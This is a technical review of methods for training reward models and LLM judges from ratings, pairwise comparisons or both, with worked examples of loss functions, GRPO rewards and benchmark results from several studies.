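Variety among the answers helps only if they vary in the property that determines their value. When Lee and colleagues kept δ at 0.02 but made the value depend on another property that varied freely at every prompt, both methods had a regret of only 0.0003. Eight solutions to a math problem may differ in length, tone and layout, but if all eight are correct, VDR can't learn from them how much an error lowers a solution's value.

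### The test on language-model answers

For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from seven datasets covering chat, mathematics, code and summaries, and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write 1,000 answers to each. They averaged the model's internal state over each answer's tokens, which gave 3,072 numbers per answer, and trained only a linear scorer on top. They had no human ratings of these answers, so they ran the experiment three times, each time treating a different existing reward model's scores as the true rewards.

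Both methods trained on the same 800 prompts, with 2 to 512 scored answers each. The scorer then chose from all 1,000 answers to each of 200 new prompts. At 512 answers per prompt, VDR's regret was 9.7% lower with one Skywork reward model, 13.0% with another, and 24.0% with ArmoRM. From 64 answers upward, the 95% confidence intervals favored VDR for all three reward models. The intervals come from five random splits of the same 1,000 prompts, so they probably understate how much the result would vary on a fresh set.

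Lee and colleagues don't claim such a consistent advantage for 2 to 32 answers per prompt, and they conclude that the better loss changes with the amount of data per prompt. This range is closest to ordinary preference data, which often has two answers per prompt. In that case, VDR has to learn 3,072 weights from 800 score differences, while VR has 1,600 scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using differences when a model or a program can score dozens of answers cheaply, but it gives a team with two human ratings per prompt little reason to switch to them.

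The result is also limited because the scorer was trained on fixed features, whereas developers normally fine-tune the whole network when they train a reward model. A fully fine-tuned network might learn to predict much of the offset from the prompt, which would reduce VR's bias and therefore VDR's advantage. Or it might fit the offsets of the training prompts but fail to predict those of new prompts.

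The scores also came from models. A scalar reward model always gives the same answer the same score, while human ratings are noisy, and noise makes VDR's estimates unstable when answers are similar. A reward model trained on comparisons also has arbitrary offsets, which may be larger than those in people's ratings. If they are, the test was unusually favorable to VDR. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment doesn't establish why one loss did better than the other.

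They also tried the idea on competition mathematics, where a reward model guided a search through possible solution steps. Each step's label reflected how often attempts that continued from it succeeded. If six attempts reached the right answer and two failed, the label was (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. These labels have a prompt-level offset, since nearly every step has a low value when the problem is hard. With a linear scorer, the search solved 16 of 100 test problems after training on pairs and 15 after VR. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10. These gaps are well within chance, and each method had only one run of the search. The pairs also recorded only which step was better, and the models were trained on them with a Bradley-Terry loss, so this wasn't a test of VDR itself. Lee and colleagues also leave open whether the theory carries over to that loss.

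### Turning comparisons into separate labels

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, approached the choice from the other direction. They started with comparisons and trained on single answers. Their method labels the winner of each comparison 1 and the loser 0, trains an ordinary classifier on the separate answers, and uses the classifier's output before the final sigmoid as the reward. For each comparison, the loss is:

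loss = −log sigmoid(r_winner) − log sigmoid(−r_loser)

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss depends on the level of the scores. With the scores of 3.5 and 2.5 from the ice example, it is 0.03 + 2.58 = 2.61. Most of that comes from the loser's score, which should be below zero. If both scores fall by 3, to 0.5 and −0.5, the loss drops to 0.95.

Sun and colleagues argue that Best-of-N needs only the right order of answers, so a reward model doesn't have to predict how likely people are to prefer each one. They tested this using existing reward models as simulated annotators, with error rates set between 5% and 38%. The language models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the reward models being trained were small and used frozen features. They measured how much choosing the best of 500 answers raised the simulated annotator's own score. Classification generally did better than Bradley-Terry,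 except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human comparisons are often noisier than that, so the result is a reason to include a classifier in a trial.

This is compatible with VR's failures because the classifier's labels are balanced on every prompt, unlike ratings. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average label is always one half and there is no offset to distort the classifier's training. But the classifier loses information in another way, since an excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one gets a 0 and a poor answer that beat a worse one gets a 1.

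Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotators compare answers to different prompts. These comparisons produced better reward models, especially when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality. Answers to different prompts tend to be further apart in reward, so the annotators made fewer mistakes. In their model of annotators, about 67% of labels on random pairs are correct at one spread of rewards, and about 78% are correct when the spread is twice as wide.

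Comparing responses across prompts also avoids the weakness in the 1 + A example, where pairs from the same prompt rarely differed, but it brings the offset back. A simulated annotator can apply one scale to every prompt, whereas a person would have to decide whether a good haiku is better than a correct tax calculation.

### Opposite results for images and video

Two recent projects outside text report opposite results, and neither isolates the effect of the loss. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on comparisons of images with a Bradley-Terry loss, and another on ratings from 1 to 5 with a squared-error loss. The second model's score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, so 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 gives 4.4. They used each model to train an image generator and preferred the results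 from the ratings model, which they say had better visual quality and fewer artifacts. They show sample images as evidence but report no measured comparison.

The labels differed as well as the losses. Annotators who gave ratings scored each image for quality and fidelity. Those who compared images followed a strict order of priorities, with agreement with the prompt first, then distortions, texture and aesthetic appeal. Xu and colleagues attribute the better images to the extra information in ratings, but the different instructions could also explain them. A cleaner test would use the same ratings for both losses, or at least collect both kinds of label for the same outputs, as HelpSteer2-Preference does for text.

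Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, found the reverse when they trained reward models to judge vehicles in generated driving videos. Their pairwise model chose the better image in 95% of test pairs, and their pointwise model did so in 91%. Both models were trained on the same kind of pairs, the pointwise one with a Bradley-Terry loss, so the main difference is that only the pairwise model receives both images together.

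The pointwise model was also handicapped because its last layer limits scores to between 0 and 1. The largest possible gap is therefore 1, so the model can never give an answer more than a 73% chance of winning, however obvious the choice. It can still get the order right, but the limit may have made training harder. The test pairs were also artificial, because Zhang and colleagues made the worse images by giving the generator less guidance and then adding distortions. Their result is relevant to a team deciding whether the trained model should see one answer or two, but it doesn't show that differences are a better training target than scores.

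### Choosing a loss for a particular task

VDR needs at least two rated answers to a prompt, so a dataset with one answer per prompt requires VR. VR also suits a team that filters answers by a fixed cut-off, which VDR's scores don't support.

If the reward model will only rank answers to the same prompt, as in Best-of-N, the choice depends mostly on where the ratings come from. Training on differences is better when annotators' standards vary from prompt to prompt, as long as the same person rated all the answers to a given prompt. It is also a good option when an automatic scorer can score dozens of varied answers per prompt. Training on single scores is better when a score means the same thing on every prompt and answers to the same prompt seldom differ in what matters, for example when a model solves most problems on every attempt and always fails the rest. With two or three human ratings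 per prompt, the evidence doesn't show that either loss is better.

In that case a team can train on a weighted mix of the two losses and choose the weight by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and checking the result on the rest. Lee and colleagues tested this in their simulation. They held out whole prompts, so that no prompt appeared in both parts, and measured the held-out error on differences, because the held-out VR loss includes the offsets and would favor a model that had fitted them. The procedure did not use the size of the offsets, but its regret was close to that of the better loss in every setting with δ above zero.

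The check based on differences failed at δ = 0 because it can't assess a property on which no pair of answers differs. A team should therefore count how many prompts have answers on both sides of the distinction it cares about, such as a correct and an incorrect solution. If almost none do, it should sample more varied answers before running the cross-validation.

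## Combining ratings and comparisons in one reward model

A team with both ratings and comparisons can combine them by putting the strength of each preference into the loss, training on one kind of label and then the other, averaging the weights of two models, or rewarding a generative judge for getting both kinds of judgment right. Most studies of these methods report a gain, but it is often hard to interpret because the combined model usually trains on more labels than the models it beats.

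### Both labels on the same answers

Few datasets have ratings and comparisons of the same answers, so tests of one format against the other often compare different data too. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators rated two answers to each prompt for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They couldn't call a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

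The annotators often disagreed, so the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and averaged them. They dropped 10% of pairs because even those three labels were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, but removing labels that disagree raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are more accurate. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse answer, is a more useful sign. It fell by 1.4 percentage points for the combined reward model when the researchers kept the widely spread pairs and used every label.

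Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the gap in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons therefore added the most information when ratings were tied.

### Putting the strength of a preference into the loss

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. Wang and colleagues tested two versions that use the strength of the preference, *m*, which is 1, 2 or 3 in their data:

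margin loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

scaled loss = −m × log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Meta's Llama 2 team introduced the margin loss, and Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss. A team with ratings could use the difference between two ratings as *m*, which also removes any prompt-level offset.

In the ice example, the ratings are 4 and 2, so *m* is 2. The table shows the three losses as the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers grows.

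| Score for A minus score for B | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 1.313 | 3.049 | 2.627 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.627 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.313 | 0.097 |

The slope of each loss determines how hard training pushes the scores apart. When A leads by 1, the slopes are 0.27 for the ordinary loss, 0.73 for the margin loss and 0.54 for the scaled loss. When A trails by 1, they are 0.73, 0.95 and 1.46. Of the three, the margin loss pushes hardest when the order is right but the gap is small, and the scaled loss pushes hardest when the order is wrong. The scaled loss has the same effect as including this pair twice in the training data. The margin and scaled losses both keep pushing the scores apart beyond a gap of 2, unlike the squared error on the difference.

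Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss on the same pairs. The models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5% on RewardBench, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin loss does worse than the scaled loss because it can keep changing predictions that are already in the right order. They also expect the scaled loss to cope better with labeling errors, since annotators make more mistakes when the difference between two responses is slight, and the scaled loss gives those pairs the least weight.

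A model trained with squared error on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0%. The researchers conclude from this that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. The 0.3-point difference is too small to favor ratings. If all prompts counted equally, sampling error alone would be about half a point for each model. The researchers also used RewardBench itself to choose among several saved versions of each model, which probably made every score a little too high. The 1.2-point gain from scaling is more convincing, but it comes from a single dataset.

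If *m* is the rating gap, two answers with equal ratings have an *m* of zero and the pair adds nothing to the scaled loss, even though comparisons are most useful for such pairs. A team with both labels could take the winner from the comparison and set *m* to 1 plus the rating gap, so that every pair counts. It would also need a rule for pairs whose loser has the higher rating, such as sending them back to annotators.

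The scale of *m* also acts as a mixing weight, even if nobody tunes it. In the margin loss, a margin of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning and a margin of 3 to 95%. Wang and colleagues used the grades without rescaling them for any kind of prompt. A team could instead multiply *m* by a constant chosen on held-out data.

### Training on ratings first and comparisons second

The combined model in the same study starts from the one trained on helpfulness ratings. The researchers trained it for two passes on the ratings, then for one pass on the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss. They wanted the second stage to start with a model that already gives better answers higher scores.

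| Loss on comparisons | RewardBench, comparisons only | RewardBench, ratings then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Only the scaled version scored higher than the ratings model it started from, which scored 93.0%. The researchers then moved the weights further in the direction the second stage had changed them, which raised the score by 0.4 points to 94.1%. They tried almost thirty distances and chose the best, so some of that gain may be luck.

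The 0.7-point gain from the second stage could come from the new labels or just from further training with a different loss. To find out which, Wang and colleagues repeated the second stage with pairs derived from the original ratings. The resulting model scored 92.9%, no better than the ratings model, so the gain seems to come from the new comparisons. This control doesn't show that mixing ratings and comparisons is better than collecting more labels of one kind, because the study included no ratings model with an equal amount of extra annotation.

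The order of the stages matters. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave 92.2%, below ratings alone. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in scale. A Bradley-Terry model's scores can range from about −35 to 5, while the ratings range from 0 to 4, so the second stage starts with very large errors.

The same freedom of scale makes the combined model's scores harder to use for filtering answers. The ratings model's scores stay close to the rating scale, where a 4 means perfectly helpful. The final combined model gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Training in sequence improves the ranking but loses the meaning of the ratings, so a team that needs to both rank and filter answers should keep the first-stage model for cut-offs.

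Comparisons that annotators made directly were also more useful for training a policy than pairs derived from ratings. On Arena-Hard, DPO lowered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's win rate from 55.7% to 52.8% with the collected comparisons and to 47.7% with the derived pairs. On AlpacaEval, which also measures wins against a GPT-4 model, the collected comparisons raised the win rate from 38.1% to 40.4%, while the derived pairs lowered it to 32.6%.

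### Merging two judges

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, combined the formats after training. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model to rate single answers and another copy to choose between two, and then merged the copies into one judge that can do both. In the simplest version, each weight in the merged model is an average:

merged weight = α × (weight in the rating judge) + (1 − α) × (weight in the ranking judge)

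If a weight is 0.20 in the rating judge and 0.40 in the ranking judge, an α of 0.5 gives a merged weight of 0.30. The final models use a variant that randomly discards some of the changes from fine-tuning and enlarges the rest before averaging. With either method, both judges need to start from the same model, or their weights won't correspond.

The training data came from a single existing dataset of ratings, which had five answers to each of 20,000 instructions, one at each score from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues made ten pairs from each set of five, used the scores to label the better answer in each pair, and had GPT-4 write a comparison of the two. The pairs therefore add no information about which answer is better, although the written comparisons might teach the judge something about why.

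The alternative to merging is joint training, in which one model trains on both datasets. The table compares the methods. For each model, the first column shows the average correlation with GPT-4's ratings on three benchmarks, and the second shows the average agreement with people's choices between two answers on three other benchmarks.

| Training | Mistral-7B, ratings | Mistral-7B, pairs | Mixtral-8x7B, ratings | Mixtral-8x7B, pairs |
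|---|---|---|---|---|
| One format only | 0.539 | 72.6% | 0.625 | 75.4% |
| Both formats jointly | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Two judges merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Joint training made ratings worse than training on ratings alone for both models, while merging improved them. On pairwise comparisons, merging improved the larger model by about 4 points and the smaller one by less than a point. On one of the three pairwise benchmarks, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the smaller merged judge scored 74.7%, compared with 80.1% for joint training.

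The 0.624 average may also be slightly too high. It includes a correlation of 0.659 on the FLASK benchmark, but the paper's main results list 0.617 for that model and 0.659 for the larger one. With 0.617, the average would be 0.610, still the best of the three.

Averaging several models can improve accuracy even when they all do the same task, so Kim and colleagues also merged pairs of judges trained on the same format with different random seeds. Two merged rating judges reached 0.517 and two merged ranking judges reached 72.2%, both slightly worse than one judge alone, so averaging alone probably doesn't explain the gain from merging the two formats. Joint training used the same data as merging, so comparing them gives good evidence that merging was the better way to use these two datasets. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain over a single-format judge comes from having more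 training examples, since the merged judge's data include both 100,000 ratings and 200,000 comparisons.

The mixing weight, α, made some difference. With simple averaging, ratings did best at 0.5 and pairwise choices at 0.3, where the ranking judge has more influence. These results compare two judging formats across all the benchmarks, so they don't show whether code needs a different α from summaries.

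Kim and colleagues can't fully explain why merging works. They suggest that the two formats are similar enough to combine but differ enough to interfere with each other during joint training. The merged judge can only rate an answer from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers. A team that wants a ten-point scale would need to train for it.

### A reward for accuracy in both formats

A judge that both rates and compares responses can give inconsistent results. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 rated one rewritten sentence 6 and another 8, but called them a tie when it compared them directly.

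They tried to reduce such contradictions by training one judge on both formats in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to apply a written rubric. DPO then makes it less sensitive to the order, length and formatting of answers. In the last stage, GRPO samples several judgments of each example and rewards them by these rules:

| Judgment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Comparison with written reasoning | 2 if the verdict matches the order of the two reference scores, otherwise 0 |
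| Rating without written reasoning | 2 minus the distance from the reference score, but never below 0 |
| Comparison without written reasoning | 2 if the verdict matches the reference verdict, otherwise 0 |

Suppose answers A and B have reference scores of 8 and 6. A judge that prefers A gets 2 points. If it rates both answers 7, it gets 1 point for each rating. The equal ratings contradict its preference for A, but it isn't penalized for the contradiction itself. Another judge might rate A at 6 and B at 8 and prefer B. It gets 0 points for all three judgments, even though they are consistent with each other.

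Yang and colleagues call this a consistency reward, but it rewards accuracy in each format. The formula doesn't compare the judge's ratings with its pairwise verdict on the same answers. A judge that became accurate in both formats would also become consistent, so the reward could still improve consistency indirectly.

Training raised the consistency between the judge's ratings and comparisons from 60.6% to 65.5% on the researchers' own benchmark, so the two formats still conflicted in about a third of cases. Leaving out the GRPO stage lowered agreement with the reference labels by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three test sets. However, that experiment measured only accuracy and removed the rewards for both formats together, so it doesn't show whether the GRPO stage made the judge more consistent or whether mixing the formats was better than using either one alone.

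All three rewards have a maximum of 2, so the balance between formats depends mainly on how many training examples each format has, and it doesn't change with the task.

### A penalty for contradictory scores

A direct penalty is possible if the judge gives its scores and its ranking in the same response. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a judge of this kind while developing an assistant for Indian languages. It reads two answers, reasons about them, gives each one a helpfulness score, and then ranks them without the option of a tie. Its reward has four main parts:

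- It gets 4 points if the ranking favors the right answer.
- It loses points for calibration errors, which are the distances between its numbers and the reference labels: 1.2 × H₁.₅(ranking error) + 0.6 × [H₁(error for A) + H₁(error for B)].
- It loses 0.5 if the scores and the ranking disagree.
- It gets −8 in total if a program can't find a verdict in its response.

H is the Huber loss, which is d²/2 for an error *d* up to a threshold (1.5 or 1 here) and grows linearly after that, so one large error doesn't dominate. The researchers limit the reward for a readable verdict to between −6 and 4, which keeps it above the −8 for an unreadable one. They then adjust the reward to keep the judge's mix of rankings close to the mix in the labels.

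For a worked case, suppose the ranking runs from 1 (A is much better) to 6 (B is much better). The reference ranking is 2, and the reference helpfulness scores are 4 for A and 2 for B. Ignoring the final adjustment, three possible responses would earn these rewards:

| Scores for A and B | Ranking | Right side | Calibration | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 3 (A slightly better) | +4 | −0.90 | 0 | 3.10 |
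| 3 and 4 | 3 (A slightly better) | +4 | −1.80 | −0.50 | 1.70 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 (B slightly better) | 0 | −3.45 | 0 | −3.45 |

In the middle row, the scores favor B but the ranking correctly favors A. Changing the ranking to favor B would remove the contradiction but lower the judge's reward from 1.70 to −3.45, while correcting the scores would raise it to 3.10. The weights therefore encourage the judge to become consistent by fixing its mistake. With a much larger penalty for contradiction, changing the ranking could also have raised the reward.

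The calibration terms also let GRPO learn from groups in which every sampled judgment favored the same side, which made up 78% of groups. If the only reward were the 4 points for the right ranking, all the judgments in such a group would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. With the calibration terms, judgments with smaller calibration errors get higher rewards.

These differences can be very small, so Raj and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. If two judgments get rewards of 3.1 and 3.0, dividing would turn them into +1 and −1, as large a difference as between a right and a wrong ranking. Subtracting the average alone gives +0.05 and −0.05.

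The 26-billion-parameter judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, while a 235-billion-parameter judge scored 87.3%. The difference was larger on the hard part of the benchmark, where the better answer has the less attractive style (86.4% versus 77.4%). This comparison can't show that the penalty for contradictions helped, because the two judges also differ in their starting models and training data. The researchers took their preference labels for Indian languages from another model, Gemini Flash, and say they haven't checked the judge against human preferences in those languages.

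The helpfulness scores are not fully absolute because an answer's score can depend on the other answers the judge reads with it, as in listwise judging. Before using these scores for filtering, a team would need to score the same answer alongside several different ones and measure how much its score changes.

### Asking a pairwise judge for scores

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a pairwise judge does better if it writes a score for each answer. They used GRPO to train three separate judges on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs. One gives only a verdict, one scores each answer, and one does both. All three performed about equally well.

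This is a clean test of the output format because the data were the same. It suggests that a pairwise judge doesn't become more accurate just by writing down scores. But the training data contained no ratings. The judge that gives only scores earned the same reward whenever it scored the better answer higher, whether the scores were 9 and 8 or 9 and 1. The Indian-language judge has targets for its scores as well as its ranking, and the score targets could make its scores more informative.

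Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, using the same pairs and no ratings. They report that it beats the pairwise judge on position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. On the correctness part of the PPE benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 53.8%, against 39.1% for the pairwise judge. A reward for being right in both orders raised the pairwise judge's score to 43.9%.

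This measure is harder on the pairwise judge. Its verdict can change when the answers swap places, while a judge that scores each answer separately gives the same verdict in either order. It can give both answers the same score, though. A more even comparison averages the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders and counts each of the single-answer judge's ties as half correct. Calculated this way from the published figures, most of the gap on PPE disappears:

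| Benchmark and model size | Pairwise judge, average of both orders | Single-answer judge, ties half correct |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, 8 billion | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| PPE Correctness, 70 billion | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| JudgeBench, 8 billion | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| JudgeBench, 70 billion | 70.8% | 68.3% |

JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the 2 to 4 point differences on it could be due to chance. The single-answer judge is more stable, but these results don't show that it is better at telling which answer is right.

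The two judges also fail in different ways, which suggests a way to combine them without further training. A team could score answers one at a time and use the pairwise judge only to break ties. The smaller single-answer judge tied on 9.4% of PPE pairs, so this would add few calls. Showing the pairwise judge each tied pair in both orders would reveal which ties it can't break either.

### Choosing a method and a mixing weight

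For a scalar reward model, the best-supported method is to train on ratings first and then on comparisons with the scaled loss. For a generative judge that has to work in both formats, merging is better supported than joint training. Merging is also easier to tune, because you can try another α by averaging the weights again and testing the result, without retraining.

None of these studies uses a separate mixing weight for each task. A team could set per-task weights by merging, but it would need a fairly large test set for every task. With 100 held-out pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 4 points, as large as the biggest pairwise gain from merging over joint training. An α that looks best for poetry on 100 pairs may therefore be no better than the one that looks best overall. It makes sense to start with one weight for all tasks and change it only for tasks where several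 hundred labels show a clear difference.

As in the pilot, the team should compare models at equal labeling cost, here the combined model and one trained on a single format. If rating both answers to a prompt takes two minutes and comparing them takes another minute, labeling 1,000 prompts in both formats costs as much as rating 1,500. If the model trained on those ratings does as well as the combined model, the team can collect one kind of label and avoid the mixing weight.

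## Training a single-response scorer from comparisons alone

A team with only comparisons can still train a judge that reads one answer, writes a critique and gives a score. The Bradley-Terry loss trains a scalar reward model to score single answers, but it can't be applied directly to a generative judge because the judge samples its score as text. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a reward for each sampled assessment. That reward is hard to choose when nobody has labeled the answer with the score it deserves.

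### A reward for each assessment

In PaTaRM, Jian and colleagues reward an assessment if its score falls on the right side of the other answer's average. Training on one comparison works as follows:

1. The judge assesses the chosen answer several times and the rejected answer several times. It reads one answer at a time, and each assessment ends in a score out of 10.
2. A program averages the scores for each answer.
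3. The program compares each score with the other answer's average. An assessment of the chosen answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average. An assessment of the rejected answer earns one if its score is below the chosen answer's average.
4. The program subtracts 0.5 if the output has the wrong tags, or 1 if the score is invalid.
5. GRPO makes the assessments with higher rewards more likely.

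As formulas, before the format penalty:

reward for assessing the chosen answer = f(score − rejected average) if the score is above the rejected average, otherwise 0

reward for assessing the rejected answer = f(chosen average − score) if the score is below the chosen average, otherwise 0

The function f sets the size of the reward. In the main version, f is 1.2 for margins up to 2 and 1.4 for larger margins.

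Suppose the judge scores the chosen answer 8, 7, 5 and 6, for an average of 6.5, and the rejected answer 4, 6, 7 and 3, for an average of 5.

| Answer | Score | Other answer's average | Margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Chosen | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Chosen | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Rejected | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Rejected | 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
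| Rejected | 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Rejected | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

If GRPO treats the four assessments of the chosen answer as one group, it subtracts their average reward of 0.95 from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of 0.55. The results are +0.81, +0.45, −1.71 and +0.45. Training therefore makes the assessment that ended in a 5 much less likely and the other three somewhat more likely.

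A score of 7 gets a reward of 1.2 if the answer was chosen and 0 if it was rejected. The judge sees neither the label nor the other answer, so it can earn rewards reliably only by basing its score on features of the answer that predict whether people prefer it.

### The larger model behind the starting scores

Jian and colleagues began with 73,381 chat, code and mathematics comparisons from public datasets. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judge each pair eight times, then used the 20,853 pairs it got right between one and six times for reinforcement learning. This filter removes easy pairs, which would teach the judge little. It also removes pairs that the model got wrong every time, some of which probably had incorrect labels.

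Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct assessed and scored each answer in the remaining pairs separately. The fine-tuning set includes only the assessments from the 17,817 pairs in which the chosen answer scored more than 2 points higher than the rejected one. PaTaRM was fine-tuned on this set before reinforcement learning. This filter and the earlier one together discarded about 47% of the original pairs.

PaTaRM needs no human ratings, but it learns from scores that a larger model wrote. Fine-tuning on those scores trains it on what a 4 or an 8 looks like before reinforcement learning begins. This barely improved its ranking ability. The 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 78.3% with fine-tuning, then to 84.3% with reinforcement learning.

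### How much a wider margin should earn

Jian and colleagues also tried a constant reward of 1.3 for any score on the right side. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy collapsed late in training, and the gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers shrank. They argue that when a tiny margin earns the full reward, training doesn't push the model to find substantial differences, so it learns fragile shortcuts instead.

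The graded reward might also help for a simpler reason: GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. Once every assessment of an answer is on the right side, a constant reward gives them all 1.3, and the judge learns nothing from the group. With the graded reward, some may earn 1.2 and others 1.4, so training continues to favor wider margins until every margin exceeds 2.

Song and colleagues found almost the opposite with a similar method, intergroup relative preference modeling (IRPM). They start from the Bradley-Terry model but treat each score as a random draw. The probability that the chosen answer wins is then an average over all combinations of assessments:

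P(chosen wins) = average of sigmoid(chosen score − rejected score) over every pairing of the two sets of scores

The 16 pairings in the example above average 0.71. Using only the two average scores would give sigmoid(1.5) = 0.82, so the judge's inconsistency lowers the estimated probability.

This average splits into a reward for each assessment, which is that assessment's average sigmoid against the other answer's scores. Song and colleagues tested this soft reward and several harder ones. The version they prefer gives +1 if a score beats the other answer's average by more than a set margin and −1 otherwise. The margin is 0 for pairs that annotators marked "better" and 1 for pairs marked "much better".

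| Score for the chosen answer | PaTaRM, graded | IRPM, soft | IRPM, margin of 0 | IRPM, margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.90 | +1 | +1 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.79 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.65 | +1 | −1 |

The soft reward made training collapse. Song and colleagues measured a steady rise in the variance of the scores, which they attribute to the way GRPO rescales rewards. If every score for the rejected answer is 3, a score of 8 for the chosen answer gets a reward of 0.993 and a score of 9 gets 0.998. In a group of two, GRPO magnifies this difference to −1 and +1, so training keeps favouring wider gaps and scores move to the ends of the scale. Raj and colleagues avoided this magnification by not dividing by the standard deviation.

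At a margin of 0, IRPM's preferred reward is equivalent to PaTaRM's constant reward, because after GRPO's rescaling, rewards of +1 and −1 have the same effect as 1.3 and 0, apart from the format penalties. Yet Song and colleagues reported no collapse when they trained the same base model, Qwen3-8B, without the larger margin for strong preferences. A constant reward alone therefore can't be enough to cause the collapse. The projects differed in their data, learning rates and starting points, and any of these could have made PaTaRM's run more likely to collapse.

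Both sets of results are consistent with a reward that stops growing once the score gap reaches some margin. PaTaRM's graded reward and IRPM's larger margin both encourage a modest gap, and neither increases the reward for a wider one. A team should plot the average gap and the spread of scores during training, since either can reveal a problem before benchmark accuracy does.

### How many assessments to sample

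More assessments make the average a steadier target. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, use the same kind of comparison and work out how much this helps. If the two answers' true average scores differ by Δ and individual scores vary around those averages with standard deviation σ, the chance that an assessment falls on the right side of the other answer's average is:

Φ(Δ / (σ × √(1 + 1/n)))

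n is the number of assessments per answer, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes normal noise of equal size for both answers. When Δ equals σ, the chance is 76% with one assessment, 79% with two, 81% with four and 83% with eight. It can't exceed 84% however many assessments the team samples, because the other side of the comparison is still a single noisy score.

Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern in practice. Going from two assessments per answer to four raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on two benchmarks from 71.6% to 74.0%, while eight gave 73.7%. Training time rises almost in proportion to the number of assessments. Jian and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took 4.4 hours to train with four assessments, 8.8 with eight and 17.3 with sixteen. Four is therefore a sensible starting point.

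### What a judge can learn from random labels

Jian and colleagues tested PaTaRM's tolerance of labeling errors by randomly flipping some preference labels. With 10–20% flipped, PaTaRM's best accuracy on RewardBench was higher than with the original labels, while a Bradley-Terry model's best accuracy fell. With 50% flipped, the Bradley-Terry model dropped to chance, while PaTaRM also dropped but then recovered.

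They suggest that mild noise helps by breaking up superficial patterns that the judge would otherwise rely on. The evidence is weak because they compare the highest points on training curves, and a curve that fluctuates more can peak higher without the model being better. Their ordinary pairwise judge also peaked higher with 20% of labels flipped (87.23%) than with none (87.16%), a difference of about two test pairs.

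The 50% result needs a different explanation. When half the labels are flipped at random, a label is equally likely to favor the better or the worse answer, so it contains no information about preferences. Whatever PaTaRM recovered must have come from what the model had already learned or from some other effect of the reward.

The graded reward could improve the judge's ranking even when the labels are meaningless. Suppose the judge gives answer B an average score of 4 and gives answer A a 7 and a 5. If A is labelled the winner, these two scores earn rewards of 1.4 and 1.2, and GRPO pushes the judge towards the 7. If B is labelled the winner, both scores earn 0 because they rank A above B, so GRPO makes no change. Training therefore widens the gap between the answers when the label matches the judge's ranking, and has no effect when it doesn't. This could improve the judge's ranking overall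 if it already ranked most of the pairs it scores consistently in the right order.

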